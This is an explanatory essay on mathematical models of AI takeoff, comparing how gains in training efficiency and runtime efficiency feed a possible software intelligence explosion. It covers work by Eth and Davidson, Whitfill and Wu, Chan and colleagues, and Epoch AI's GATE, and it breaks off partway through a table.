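# Training efficiency and runtime efficiency as separate channels in models of AI takeoff

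## What training efficiency and runtime efficiency are, and how each speeds up AI research

Models of AI takeoff describe mathematically how fast AI could improve once AI systems do much of the research. Many recent models consider only software, meaning everything in an AI system except the chips (architectures, training methods, data and code). Better software gives a developer more or better automated researchers, which then find further software improvements. Under some conditions this loop speeds up on its own, even with a fixed stock of hardware, and the literature calls that a software intelligence explosion. I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965 (Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*), and the central equation in current work comes from a 1995 paper on economic growth by Charles Jones.

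Software progress can feed this loop by letting developers train models with less compute or run them with less compute. Some takeoff models combine the two into one number, and others keep them separate. The choice matters because the two savings benefit a developer in different ways.

### Training, experiments and running

To train a language model, a developer feeds it a very large body of text and other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Running the trained model, also called inference, means using those parameters to read a request and produce an answer. The developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies at once as its chips allow. Developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, while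 a single running instance needs a few dozen. The hardware used to train a model can therefore run many copies of it afterwards. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that it could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a frontier model of the time, each producing about ten words a second.

A developer trying to improve its AI uses compute to train models and to test ideas in experiments before committing a full training run to them. Once AI can do research, the developer also needs compute to run the automated researchers.

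Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, with only about a tenth of that going to the final training runs behind its released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of R&D compute spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reviewed the available data on research inputs and found no figures for how much compute goes to running AI for research.

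### What a doubling of each efficiency buys

Training efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model to a given capability. Runtime efficiency is how little compute it takes to run a model at a given level of performance. Each doubles when the compute required halves.

In a hypothetical example, a developer owns 10,000 chips and buys no more. Training its best automated researcher takes the whole cluster 100 days, or one million chip-days. Each copy of the finished model then needs 10 chips to run, so the cluster can run 1,000 copies at once.

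If runtime efficiency doubles, each copy needs five chips, so the cluster runs 2,000 copies, twice as many as before. The copies are still exactly as good at research.

If training efficiency doubles instead, the 1,000 copies already running gain nothing. The developer could retrain an equally good model in 50 days, but it would more likely train for the full 100 days and get a model that would have required two million chip-days under the old methods. That model would be a better researcher, though these figures aren't enough to calculate how much better.

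The better model probably also needs more compute to run. Eth and Davidson draw on the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 DeepMind result on how to divide training compute between the size of a model and the amount of data. When training compute or training efficiency doubles, the best model size grows by a factor of the square root of two. A copy of the new model would then need about 14 chips, so the cluster would hold roughly 700 copies, which are better researchers than the 1,000 it held before.

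Most improvements affect both training and runtime efficiency. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, mainly improve runtime efficiency. Other techniques let a smaller model match the performance of a larger one, and these improve training efficiency even more than runtime efficiency. Eth and Davidson reason from the Chinchilla law that a model Z times smaller takes 1/Z as much computation to run and 1/Z² as much to train, because it needs only 1/Z as much data and each piece of data takes 1/Z of the computation. In the example, a technique that halved the model's size would allow 2,000 copies and cut the computation needed for training to a quarter. They expected the two efficiencies to grow at roughly similar rates across all kinds of improvement, but this is a guess about the average, and a single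 advance may improve one much more than the other.

They also warn against double counting. A developer can use a training gain to make a smaller, cheaper model that is as good as the old one, or to make a more capable model, but cannot use the whole gain for both.

Forecasters often express these efficiencies as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. After runtime efficiency doubles, the 10,000 chips do the work that 20,000 did before when they run AI researchers, but still do the work of 10,000 when they train models. Training and runtime therefore have separate quantities of effective compute, although much of the literature uses the same term for both. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the number of copies that can run as A × K / c, where K is the physical compute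 available for running them, c is the effective compute that one researcher requires, and A is the quality of the algorithms. If K is 10,000 and c is 10, raising A from 1 to 2 raises the number of copies from 1,000 to 2,000.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If each run counts as one researcher-day, OpenAI could generate 20 million researcher-days of work per day. The researchers allow for a factor of ten in either direction. They also assume that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current systems, which is far from certain.

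### The law of motion for software

A count of researchers is not yet a rate of progress. To connect the two, takeoff models borrow Jones's equation for how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of the software, dA/dt is how fast that level is rising, and E is research effort, the total amount of research labour at work at a given moment. (Some versions put a constant in front. It changes the speed and leaves the conditions below alone.) The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, because the left side then becomes the growth rate, the thing people have in mind when they talk about efficiency doubling every so many months:

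growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research effort adds up when many researchers work at once. Some of them will duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) follows economists in calling this the "stepping-on-toes effect". If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, but if λ is 0.5, it makes progress only about 41% faster.

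The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each time a fixed team doubles A, the growth rate of A halves. A higher β means a steeper fall. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between model size and data.

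The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. This is because, when effort grows at a steady percentage rate, A can grow steadily only if the top and bottom of the fraction E^λ / A^β grow at the same rate, which requires A to grow λ/β times as fast as E. For instance, if λ is 1, β is 2 and effort doubles every year, software efficiency eventually doubles every two years, and r is 0.5. Researchers can therefore estimate r before AI does any of the research, using the growth rate of an efficiency and the growth rate of the human effort behind it.

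### Why the threshold is r = 1

Now suppose full automation, so that AI can do every task in AI research and human labour no longer counts for much. Hardware stays fixed. If research effort is proportional to A, the rest follows in three lines:

E = kA

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Here k is a constant, which in the invented cluster is 1,000, the number of copies at the starting efficiency. The last line contains the whole result. As A rises, the growth rate rises only if the exponent λ − β is positive, which is the same as saying that r is greater than 1. At exactly 1 the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. Below 1, software goes on improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, and it marks the same boundary, but the numbers on either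 side of it are not comparable.)

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two outcomes with a toy case in which one automated researcher writes one paper a month and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers write the next 6 papers in three months, four researchers write the following 18 in four and a half months, and progress fizzles. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the second takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month, so progress accelerates. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

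If the second case continued forever, it would produce infinitely many doublings within eight months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to follow the curve that far. Hardware speed is limited, so r must eventually fall below 1, and r > 1 is best read as meaning that progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

The simple version also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. If new ideas need testing on chips, more researchers on the same cluster may have to queue for them. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that, in that case, the equation overstates the chance of an explosion. Whitfill and Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to try to measure how well research labour can replace experiments. Labour replaced compute easily when they counted raw compute, but hardly at all when they counted experiments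 near the size of the largest models. The question remains open, and it is a problem for every version of the argument, whichever efficiency is used.

### Which efficiency is A?

The derivation's first line, E = kA, is an assumption about the world, and the rest is algebra. To judge that assumption, we need to know which efficiency A stands for and why effort should grow with it.

Doubling runtime efficiency doubles the number of copies, so if a copy is a unit of effort, E doubles. λ already accounts for any loss from having so many researchers at once. Training efficiency produces a better model instead, so its effect on E can't be found by counting copies. Chan and colleagues reach r > 1 in both cases, but for training they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the capability gains, a step they call "potentially questionable". In the invented cluster,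 where about 700 better copies replace 1,000 old ones, effort doubles only if each new copy does the work of nearly three old ones. A somewhat better researcher might be worth ten mediocre ones, or might only save a little time on tasks that the old model could already do. In a research note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress as the most uncertain in the chain.

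Published definitions of A differ accordingly. Cunningham and colleagues define it by the training compute needed to reach a given capability, and they add a separate step between A and research, whose strength has to be measured separately. Epoch AI uses a runtime measure, defining A as the research hours that AI systems produce when run on a given amount of compute. Ord points out that a model based on runtime efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion", because no individual AI in it becomes more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the automated researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

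Chan and colleagues say that existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency. But the step from A to E is most secure for runtime efficiency, and it is unknown whether the returns to research are similar for the two. A model that keeps the two efficiencies as separate variables avoids this mismatch, but r > 1 is then no longer the whole condition.

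## The view that one measure of software progress is enough

Eth and Davidson deal with the mismatch through their choice of units. They count software as having doubled when AI's total cognitive output rises as much as it would if the developer could run twice as many copies of every model. Halving the compute needed to run each copy therefore counts as one doubling. So does a better model, if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. Research effort then rises in proportion to A whatever kind of progress raised A, and r > 1 is the only condition.

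Modelers have good reasons to want a single variable. The feedback loop depends on how much research the AI systems do, regardless of whether the extra research comes from more copies or better ones. Most improvements raise both training and runtime efficiency, and a developer can convert training gains into extra copies if it values those more than extra quality. A single-variable model also needs only one growth rate for software and one for research effort, and there is little data even for those.

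The drawback of this definition is that nobody has measured A in these units. Doing so would require knowing how many old copies a better model is worth, and Eth and Davidson admit that the unit is even "murkier" before full automation. In practice, they measure efficiency and then adjust for what that measure leaves out.

### From efficiency data to a value of r

They start from Epoch AI's estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. They think this is too slow because it omits gains made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompting and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps). For runtime efficiency, they use an informal analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which the number of tokens a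 dollar buys at a given level of performance doubled about every 3.6 months from November 2021. They think this is too fast because some of the gain came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They choose a value between the two estimates and conclude that both efficiencies double about every six months.

So the six-month figure is a compromise between two unequal measurements, and it can't also serve as evidence that the two rates are equal.

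For r, they start mainly from a published estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. They then raise it, perhaps by as much as a factor of two, to account for fine-tuning, scaffolding and methods that make models think faster, all of which multiply the gains from better training. Anthropic informally estimated that gains made after training were equivalent to multiplying training compute by 3 each year, compared with 2.8 for better training algorithms, which supports an adjustment of about that size.

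They also allow up to another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency measures miss. Their evidence is mostly that developers generally get much more excited about releases like GPT-4, a more capable successor to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, than about releases like GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mainly a cheaper version of GPT-3.5. This is weak support for a number, since GPT-4 also used more hardware and commercial excitement isn't research output. The starting figure may also already include some of the capability gain, because a developer can use better training efficiency to make a more capable model. With these adjustments, their best guess for r is about 1 to 4.

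Eth and Davidson then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical data come from years when hardware was growing quickly. More chips let researchers run more experiments and pick the easy improvements that appeared at each new scale. With fixed hardware, both advantages disappear. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute. An estimate of r that credits researchers with the whole gain is too high.

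The pace of progress varies greatly across the new range. If research effort rises in proportion to A, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, which is twice as long when r is 0.5 and about 71% as long when r is 2. Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Starting from a doubling time of one month, an r of 0.7 gives roughly a thirtyfold improvement in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion, with hardware fixed and no deliberate human effort to stop it, between 30% and 60%. They also say that the assumption behind r, a fixed number of software doublings for each doubling of cumulative research, is one of the likelier sources of error in their analysis.

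### Cheaper experiments and the compute bottleneck

A single software variable could also help with the shortage of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu model that shortage directly. In their model A multiplies the compute available for running AI researchers, and the resulting A × K / c copies join the human staff H to give total research labour L:

L = H + A × K / c

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × F(K_res, L)^λ

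Here θ (theta) is a constant, K_res is the compute available for experiments, and F combines compute and labour into effective research effort. Doubling both inputs doubles F. What happens when only labour grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a fixed stock of experiment compute. If it is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however many researchers there are. In the notation used above, their conditions for explosive growth are:

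| Elasticity of substitution | Condition |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r > 1/(1 − γ) |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

γ (gamma) is the weight of compute in research, so if compute counts for half, r has to exceed 2. The last row requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then produce an explosion without any AI researchers.

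In these equations, A increases the number of researchers but not the compute for experiments. Yet many experiments are training runs, and better training efficiency reduces the compute they need. Eth and Davidson give the example of algorithms efficient enough to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. Every researcher with a laptop could then run experiments at that scale without buying more hardware.

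Suppose, then, that A multiplies experiment compute as well as the compute for running researchers, and that human labour is negligible. Doubling A now doubles both inputs, which doubles F, and the equation reduces to:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If software progress makes all of a developer's compute more effective by the same factor, the result is the simple model again. Neither input becomes scarce relative to the other, so the threshold is r > 1 for every value of σ. This is probably the best argument for using one variable.

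A developer can use a gain in training efficiency to run more experiments or to train a better model, but it can't get the full benefit of both. In the invented cluster, a full-size training run takes one million chip-days. If training efficiency doubles and the developer keeps its model at the same capability, a full-size experiment takes 500,000 chip-days, and the developer can run twice as many. If it moves on to the better model that would have needed two million chip-days under the old methods, a full-size experiment still takes one million, and the developer can run only as many as before.

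The argument also needs the two efficiencies to rise together. Quantization, for instance, mainly lets the cluster hold more researchers, and does much less to make their training experiments cheaper. (Experiments that consist mostly of generating text, such as tests of synthetic data, are an exception.)

Whitfill and Wu try a second version of their model in which the developer always moves on to the better model. This version replaces raw experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute, times a factor x for how well results carry over from smaller runs. Algorithm quality, A, cancels out of this ratio because better algorithms increase effective compute for experiments and for the frontier model by the same proportion.

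The factor x can be large. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, and if every experiment could be that small, x would be 1,000. But a constant x doesn't change the explosion condition. Extrapolation would remove the bottleneck only if it kept improving as models grew. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly find better methods, and Eth and Davidson expect that plentiful AI labour would also get more out of each experiment, by catching bugs before a run starts and stopping the run once the result is clear.

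Whitfill and Wu fitted these two versions to their company data and got the opposite results described earlier, with σ at 2.58 for raw compute and −0.10 for near-frontier experiments. σ can't be negative in the model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

The versions reach different conclusions because they define the price of compute differently. Over the period, raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as we would expect if compute can replace labor. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By this measure, the companies spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that labor could not replace it.

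Neither estimate is solid. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, which suggests that outsiders know this ratio poorly. The level of the ratio doesn't affect σ, but a change over time would. The near-frontier estimate is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the result depends on changes in headcount.

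The raw-compute estimate also has a weakness, since it depends on how compute prices are calculated. Under a different calculation, σ falls to 0.89, slightly below the threshold between the two outcomes, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all their checks. The near-frontier estimate stays between about −0.8 and 0.1 in all the checks.

### If all progress came through one efficiency

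Chan and colleagues set the compute bottleneck aside and ask what A should measure. Ideally it would cover both efficiency and capability, but they find it "frustratingly" unclear how to weigh one against the other, so they work through two extreme cases, each assuming full automation.

If all software progress reduces the compute needed to run models, then A is runtime efficiency, the number of copies rises in proportion to A, and the threshold is r > 1, as in the derivation above.

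Now suppose that all progress reduces the compute needed for training, and that the developer uses every gain to make its AI models more capable. Then A measures training efficiency, and nothing in the takeoff model adds copies. The threshold is still r > 1, but only because Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers grows linearly with the capability gains, so doubling training efficiency counts as doubling the workforce.

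If we replace that assumption and let the effective number of researchers grow as A^m, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(mλ−β), and the condition becomes r > 1/m. If doubling training efficiency makes the workforce only about 41% more effective, m is 0.5 and r has to exceed 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware. If the doubling makes the workforce four times as effective, m is 2 and r only has to exceed 0.5. Chan and colleagues allow for an error in this second direction, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

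Real progress also raises both efficiencies at once, which neither case covers. Chan and colleagues write that a proper estimate would include both and weigh them against each other, but leave that to later work.

They also use the single variable to calculate a timetable. They average estimates from three subfields of AI research to set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate for training efficiency, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months.

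However, a λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Whitfill and Wu cap λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the calculation gives about 23 months, which is still fast. The explosion condition depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but the timetable also depends on their difference.

### Training data and headcount conclusions

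All of this is still open to the objection that r is estimated from training efficiency, while the workforce grows with runtime efficiency. Eth and Davidson concede that an r above 1 in the image-recognition data isn't straightforwardly a condition for an explosion.

Eth and Davidson reply that the two efficiencies seem to improve at similar rates. OpenAI measured both for image recognition. The compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. The compute needed to train one fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. If the same research effort produced both gains, similar growth rates imply a similar r, and an r above 1 for training means an r above 1 for running. Eth and Davidson call r for training a "rough indicator", and add that if better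 models help AI research more than cheaper copies do, a high value is an even stronger sign of an explosion.

That seems a fair description, but the match comes from one field in the years before large language models dominated AI. For language models, their own starting figures were 8 months for training and 3.6 months for running. If the gap were real, it would favour an explosion, because faster runtime progress from the same research effort means a higher r. But an unknown part of the gap comes from hardware prices and profit margins.

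Tadepalli tries to measure r for runtime efficiency more directly, mainly using the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. This fall implies that runtime efficiency doubles about every seven months. Dividing that growth rate by the growth rate of research inputs, which Tadepalli takes mainly from staff numbers at AI companies, gives an r of about 1.36.

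But the figure comes from a few open models over a short period, so Tadepalli pools it with three estimates from training. The doubling time becomes about nine months, and r falls to about 1.07. This relies again on the assumption that training rates can stand in for runtime rates. Because r is so close to 1, a 10% difference between the two rates could determine whether progress accelerates or fades.

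Whitfill and Wu have since worked with Cunningham and colleagues on models with several separate links between AI capabilities and further progress. In these models, acceleration depends on the product of the strengths of all the links around each feedback loop. They roughly estimate that the loops aren't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. This estimate is for research that AI has only partly automated, so r could still be above 1 after full automation.

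## The view that training and running need separate requirements

Two years before his paper with Eth, Tom Davidson wrote *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Its Full Takeoff Model covers the whole economy, including the chip industry, and has one compute requirement for training an AI and another for running it. The training requirement determines which tasks AI can do, and the runtime requirement determines how many copies a given stock of chips can run.

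Davidson wanted to forecast how long AI would take to get from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do practically all of these tasks as well as a human professional. He assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that later software progress only reduces that amount.

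In the long version, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains why full automation depends on a runtime requirement as well as a training requirement. If AI can do half of all cognitive tasks but there is only enough compute to run one copy, people still have to do nearly all the work. To take over email writing, for instance, AI would have to write more emails than all the people in the world do.

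### The default numbers

Modelers count compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would take 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP per second to run, both with 2020 algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of tasks would need 10^32 FLOP of training, or 10,000 times less, though he thought the gap could be anywhere from a factor of 10 to 100 million.

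The training figure comes mostly from Bio Anchors, a framework by Ajeya Cotra that estimates compute needs partly by comparison with brains and evolution. The running figure is 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times a standard median estimate for the human brain. Davidson gives a rental price of a dollar an hour for a chip that does about 10^14 FLOP per second. At that price, one copy of AGI would cost about $100 an hour to run before any software progress.

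Training has a total and running has a rate, so dividing one by the other gives a length of time: 10^20 seconds, or about three trillion years. The compute that trains AGI once could keep a single copy running for that long, or a great many copies for a few months. Suppose training takes 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, and the developer then uses the same chips to run the finished model:

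copies = 10^36 / (10^7 × 10^16) = 10^13

That is ten trillion copies on the day training ends. Davidson gets the same figure and compares it with the tens of thousands of people who then worked on software for leading AI systems. With so many copies, the running requirement rarely holds back automation in his simulations, and ignoring it usually changes the results by less than a year.

The same division has a less obvious consequence, which is that an AGI that is easier to train starts out with fewer copies. If training takes 10^31 FLOP and the running requirement stays the same, the developer can run 100 million copies. At 10^28 FLOP, it can run 100,000, and Davidson warns that below about this level there may be too few to speed up research much. (An AGI that was easier to train might also be a smaller model that costs less to run, in which case the number of copies would fall more slowly.)

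### One software variable for both requirements

The model has two requirements but only one kind of software progress. Its documentation, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, lists one variable for software efficiency and one for hardware efficiency. Together they determine a single stock of effective compute, which goes to producing goods and services, to research, and to the largest training run. Davidson defines a doubling of software as having exactly the same effect as doubling the quantity of physical FLOP.

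If software becomes 100 times as efficient, training AGI takes 10^34 physical FLOP and running a copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second, about the output of one of the chips that Davidson prices. The cluster needed to train AGI in four months is then 100 times smaller, but it can still run ten trillion copies afterwards, because the ratio of the training requirement to the running requirement is still 10^20 seconds.

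With two efficiency variables, the ratio between the training and running requirements could change. If only running took 100 times less compute, the original cluster could run a quadrillion copies when training ended. If only training took 100 times less compute, the developer could finish training with a cluster a hundredth of the size, which could then run 100 billion copies. Davidson's model can't represent either case. In it, an advance like quantization has to count as an efficiency gain for both training and running.

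The explosion condition, that r is above 1, is therefore much the same as in the models with one variable, and a shortage of compute for experiments can still slow progress. Davidson estimated r at about 1.25 from rough historical data, measuring research effort by cumulative spending. He gave about a 65% chance to a temporary period in which AGIs improve software faster and faster on roughly fixed hardware.

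### Longer thinking in place of a larger training run

Developers with enough compute to run a huge number of copies can reach full automation sooner by training a weaker model and letting it use more compute on each task. The model can then reason longer or try many answers. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which choosing the best of 100 answers to maths problems helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

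One of his examples starts with a training run of 10^34 FLOP, a hundredth of what AGI requires. A cluster that finishes this run in four months performs 10^27 FLOP per second. If the developer had an AGI, the cluster could run 100 billion copies of it, at 10^16 FLOP per second each. The weaker model needs more compute to do the same work. If using 100 times less compute for training means needing 100 times more to run the model, matching one AGI takes 10^18 FLOP per second, and the cluster can do the work of one billion AGIs.

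Davidson isn't sure of this exchange rate, and in another example he supposes that 10 times less training takes 100 times more thinking. The difference is large when the developer cuts training a long way. With a four-month training run and the same chips used for running, the cluster's output is equivalent to the following numbers of AGIs:

| Training run, in FLOP | 10 times less training takes 10 times more running compute | 10 times less training takes 100 times more running compute |
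|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 10^35 | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 10^34 | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 10^33 | 10 million | 10,000 |

The numbers fall quickly because the smaller training run needs fewer chips, and each AGI-equivalent then needs more of them to run. At the bottom right, the developer has an AI workforce no bigger than the human workforce it started with. The trade looks attractive mainly because the default gap between training and runtime requirements is so wide. If AGI took only 10^28 FLOP to train, the developer could run 100,000 copies to begin with. Training with 100 times less compute would leave it with the equivalent of ten, even at the better exchange rate.

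Davidson's model has a parameter that caps how far extra runtime compute can substitute for training compute. He thought this substitution could reduce the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more, and that including it brought his best-guess date forward by about five years. Epoch AI later measured much shorter ranges for single techniques, which reduced training compute by a factor of roughly 10 to 40.

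An outside reviewer who commented before publication found the trade-off switched off. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer argued that developers would almost certainly make this trade and that the results were too sensitive to it to leave it out. Davidson had written that experiments supported the trade over a few factors of ten, while theory seemed to allow it almost indefinitely. The reviewer disagreed about the theory and cited an analysis that put the limit at about a factor of 1,000. The published summary includes the possibility as one of several reasons why Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, rather than 2053 as in Bio Anchors.

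### Doubts about the 2023 values

More fundamentally, the reviewer objected to estimating compute needs from the brain at all. Artificial networks have less noise than brains and perform sequential steps much faster. They also learn by backpropagation, which traces errors back through the network to adjust its parameters. For reasons like these, the reviewer wouldn't have been surprised if a network could match the brain with 1% as many connections, a number within a factor of ten of existing systems at the time. The default requirements would then be far too high.

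Davidson conceded that his training figure was higher than some other people's, and he reran the simulations with a median of about 10^31 FLOP. The median date for full automation came almost ten years earlier, and the median time from 20% to 100% automation fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks the number is too high, but a weaker one to someone who doubts that AGI's requirements should be described as a fixed amount of compute with 2020 algorithms. The reviewer thought that a new technique like chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, might suddenly make AGI feasible, and that measures of algorithmic efficiency wouldn't capture this.

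The same comments also dispute the idea that better software multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. They cite a comparison of the transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture for processing sequences such as text, in which the transformer's advantage grew as training compute increased. If that pattern held from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, a constant multiplier would understate the gain by a factor of about 150. These figures are for training, and the compute needed to run a model would not necessarily fall by the same factor. That would be a reason to model training and runtime efficiency separately, although one change of architecture is weak evidence for an extrapolation over twelve orders of magnitude.

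The 2023 values are now mainly of historical interest. Their base year is slightly unclear, because Davidson's report refers to 2020 algorithms and the Monte Carlo analysis on the model's website refers to 2022 algorithms. Davidson assumed that software for training AGI doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years, so two years of progress is less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

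That doubling time has changed much more. Davidson's original figure was deliberately conservative, as most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. His later estimate with Eth was about six months. Over five years, software becomes 4 times as efficient at the original rate and about 1,000 times as efficient at the later one.

A later update of the model also cut the training requirement for AGI to about 10^32 FLOP, because AI could already do a small share of AI research tasks. If the running requirement stays at 10^16 FLOP per second, the number of copies that could be run falls from ten trillion to one billion. Eth and Davidson estimated only hundreds of thousands of copies for a real frontier model in 2025. The gap between training and running requirements was therefore far narrower than the 2023 default, and developers had much less spare running compute to trade for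 training.

### How GATE divides compute

Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model, as it explains in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, and later built its own model, *GATE* (2025), which simulates how investment in AI leads to automation and economic growth. GATE too has separate requirements for training and running AI, and a single efficiency term for software.

In GATE, an imaginary planner manages the world economy to get the most value from consumption over time. At each moment, the planner divides effective compute between training and running:

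D + C_I ≤ Q × S

D is the effective compute that goes to training, C_I is the amount that goes to running AI on all tasks, Q is the usable physical compute and S is software efficiency. A doubling of S doubles the total, and the planner can spend the increase on either use. Compute spent on training adds to the size of the largest training run, C_T. Compute spent on running produces "digital workers", each able to do as much of a task as one human. Their number is the compute assigned to the task divided by the amount that one worker needs, R:

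R = R_min × max(1, T / C_T)^m

Here T is the training compute at which AI can do the task with the least running compute, R_min. Each digital worker needs only R_min if the largest training run uses at least T, and more if the run is smaller. The exponent m determines how much extra running compute is needed to compensate for less training compute. It lies between about 1 and 2, which matches the two columns of the table above.

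The planner can make this trade only up to a limit. In one example, the largest training run is 10^30 FLOP, m is 2, and longer thinking can multiply running compute by at most 100. AI can then do tasks that would normally need a training run of 10^31 FLOP, using 100 times the minimum running compute. It can't do harder tasks, however much running compute the planner has.

Under these equations, larger training runs eventually stop being useful. Once C_T is large enough for the hardest task, AI can do every task with the minimum runtime compute, and more training doesn't expand the range of tasks or reduce the compute needed to run a worker. Further software progress helps only by increasing the number of digital workers. GATE can represent a model that does the same tasks better than a human only as a larger number of human-level workers.

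The feedback to software is also less direct than in the models of the previous sections. The growth of S depends on how much money the planner spends on software research, and on a ceiling that slows progress as S approaches it. Digital workers speed up research by raising economic output, some of which the planner can invest in research. So GATE is better suited to questions about the economy than to testing whether AI researchers could cause an explosion on fixed hardware. Epoch AI cautions that GATE's numerical results are much less reliable than the general patterns.

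Epoch AI acknowledges that a single measure of effective compute doesn't distinguish cheaper AI from more capable AI. A technique that only reduces running costs makes existing tasks cheaper to automate, but it doesn't necessarily let AI do new ones. In *GATE*, that saving has to raise S, which also makes training compute more effective and so extends the range of tasks AI can do. Conversely, a new architecture can let AI do new tasks while making the old ones only slightly cheaper. Because the single measure combines these effects, the model may predict important stages of automation too early or too late. Epoch AI kept it because researchers don't understand the relationship between the two kinds of progress well enough to model them separately.

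## The view that only cheaper running should be counted

A modeller who doesn't know how to weigh runtime efficiency against capability can avoid the problem by leaving capability gains out. In such a model, automated researchers never get better at research, and software progress only reduces the compute that each copy needs. A is then runtime efficiency, and E = kA is the number of copies.

Chan and colleagues write that runtime efficiency "maps most directly" onto the size of an automated workforce. Researchers who count only copies mostly do so to simplify a calculation or to get a cautious estimate, and they still expect AI to become more capable.

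### The toy model in full

Eth and Davidson built their toy model this way. Every automated researcher keeps writing one paper a month, and papers can only lower the compute that a researcher needs. Carried through four doublings, the two cases look like this:

| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers, tripling each time | Months | Papers, rising by half each time | Months |
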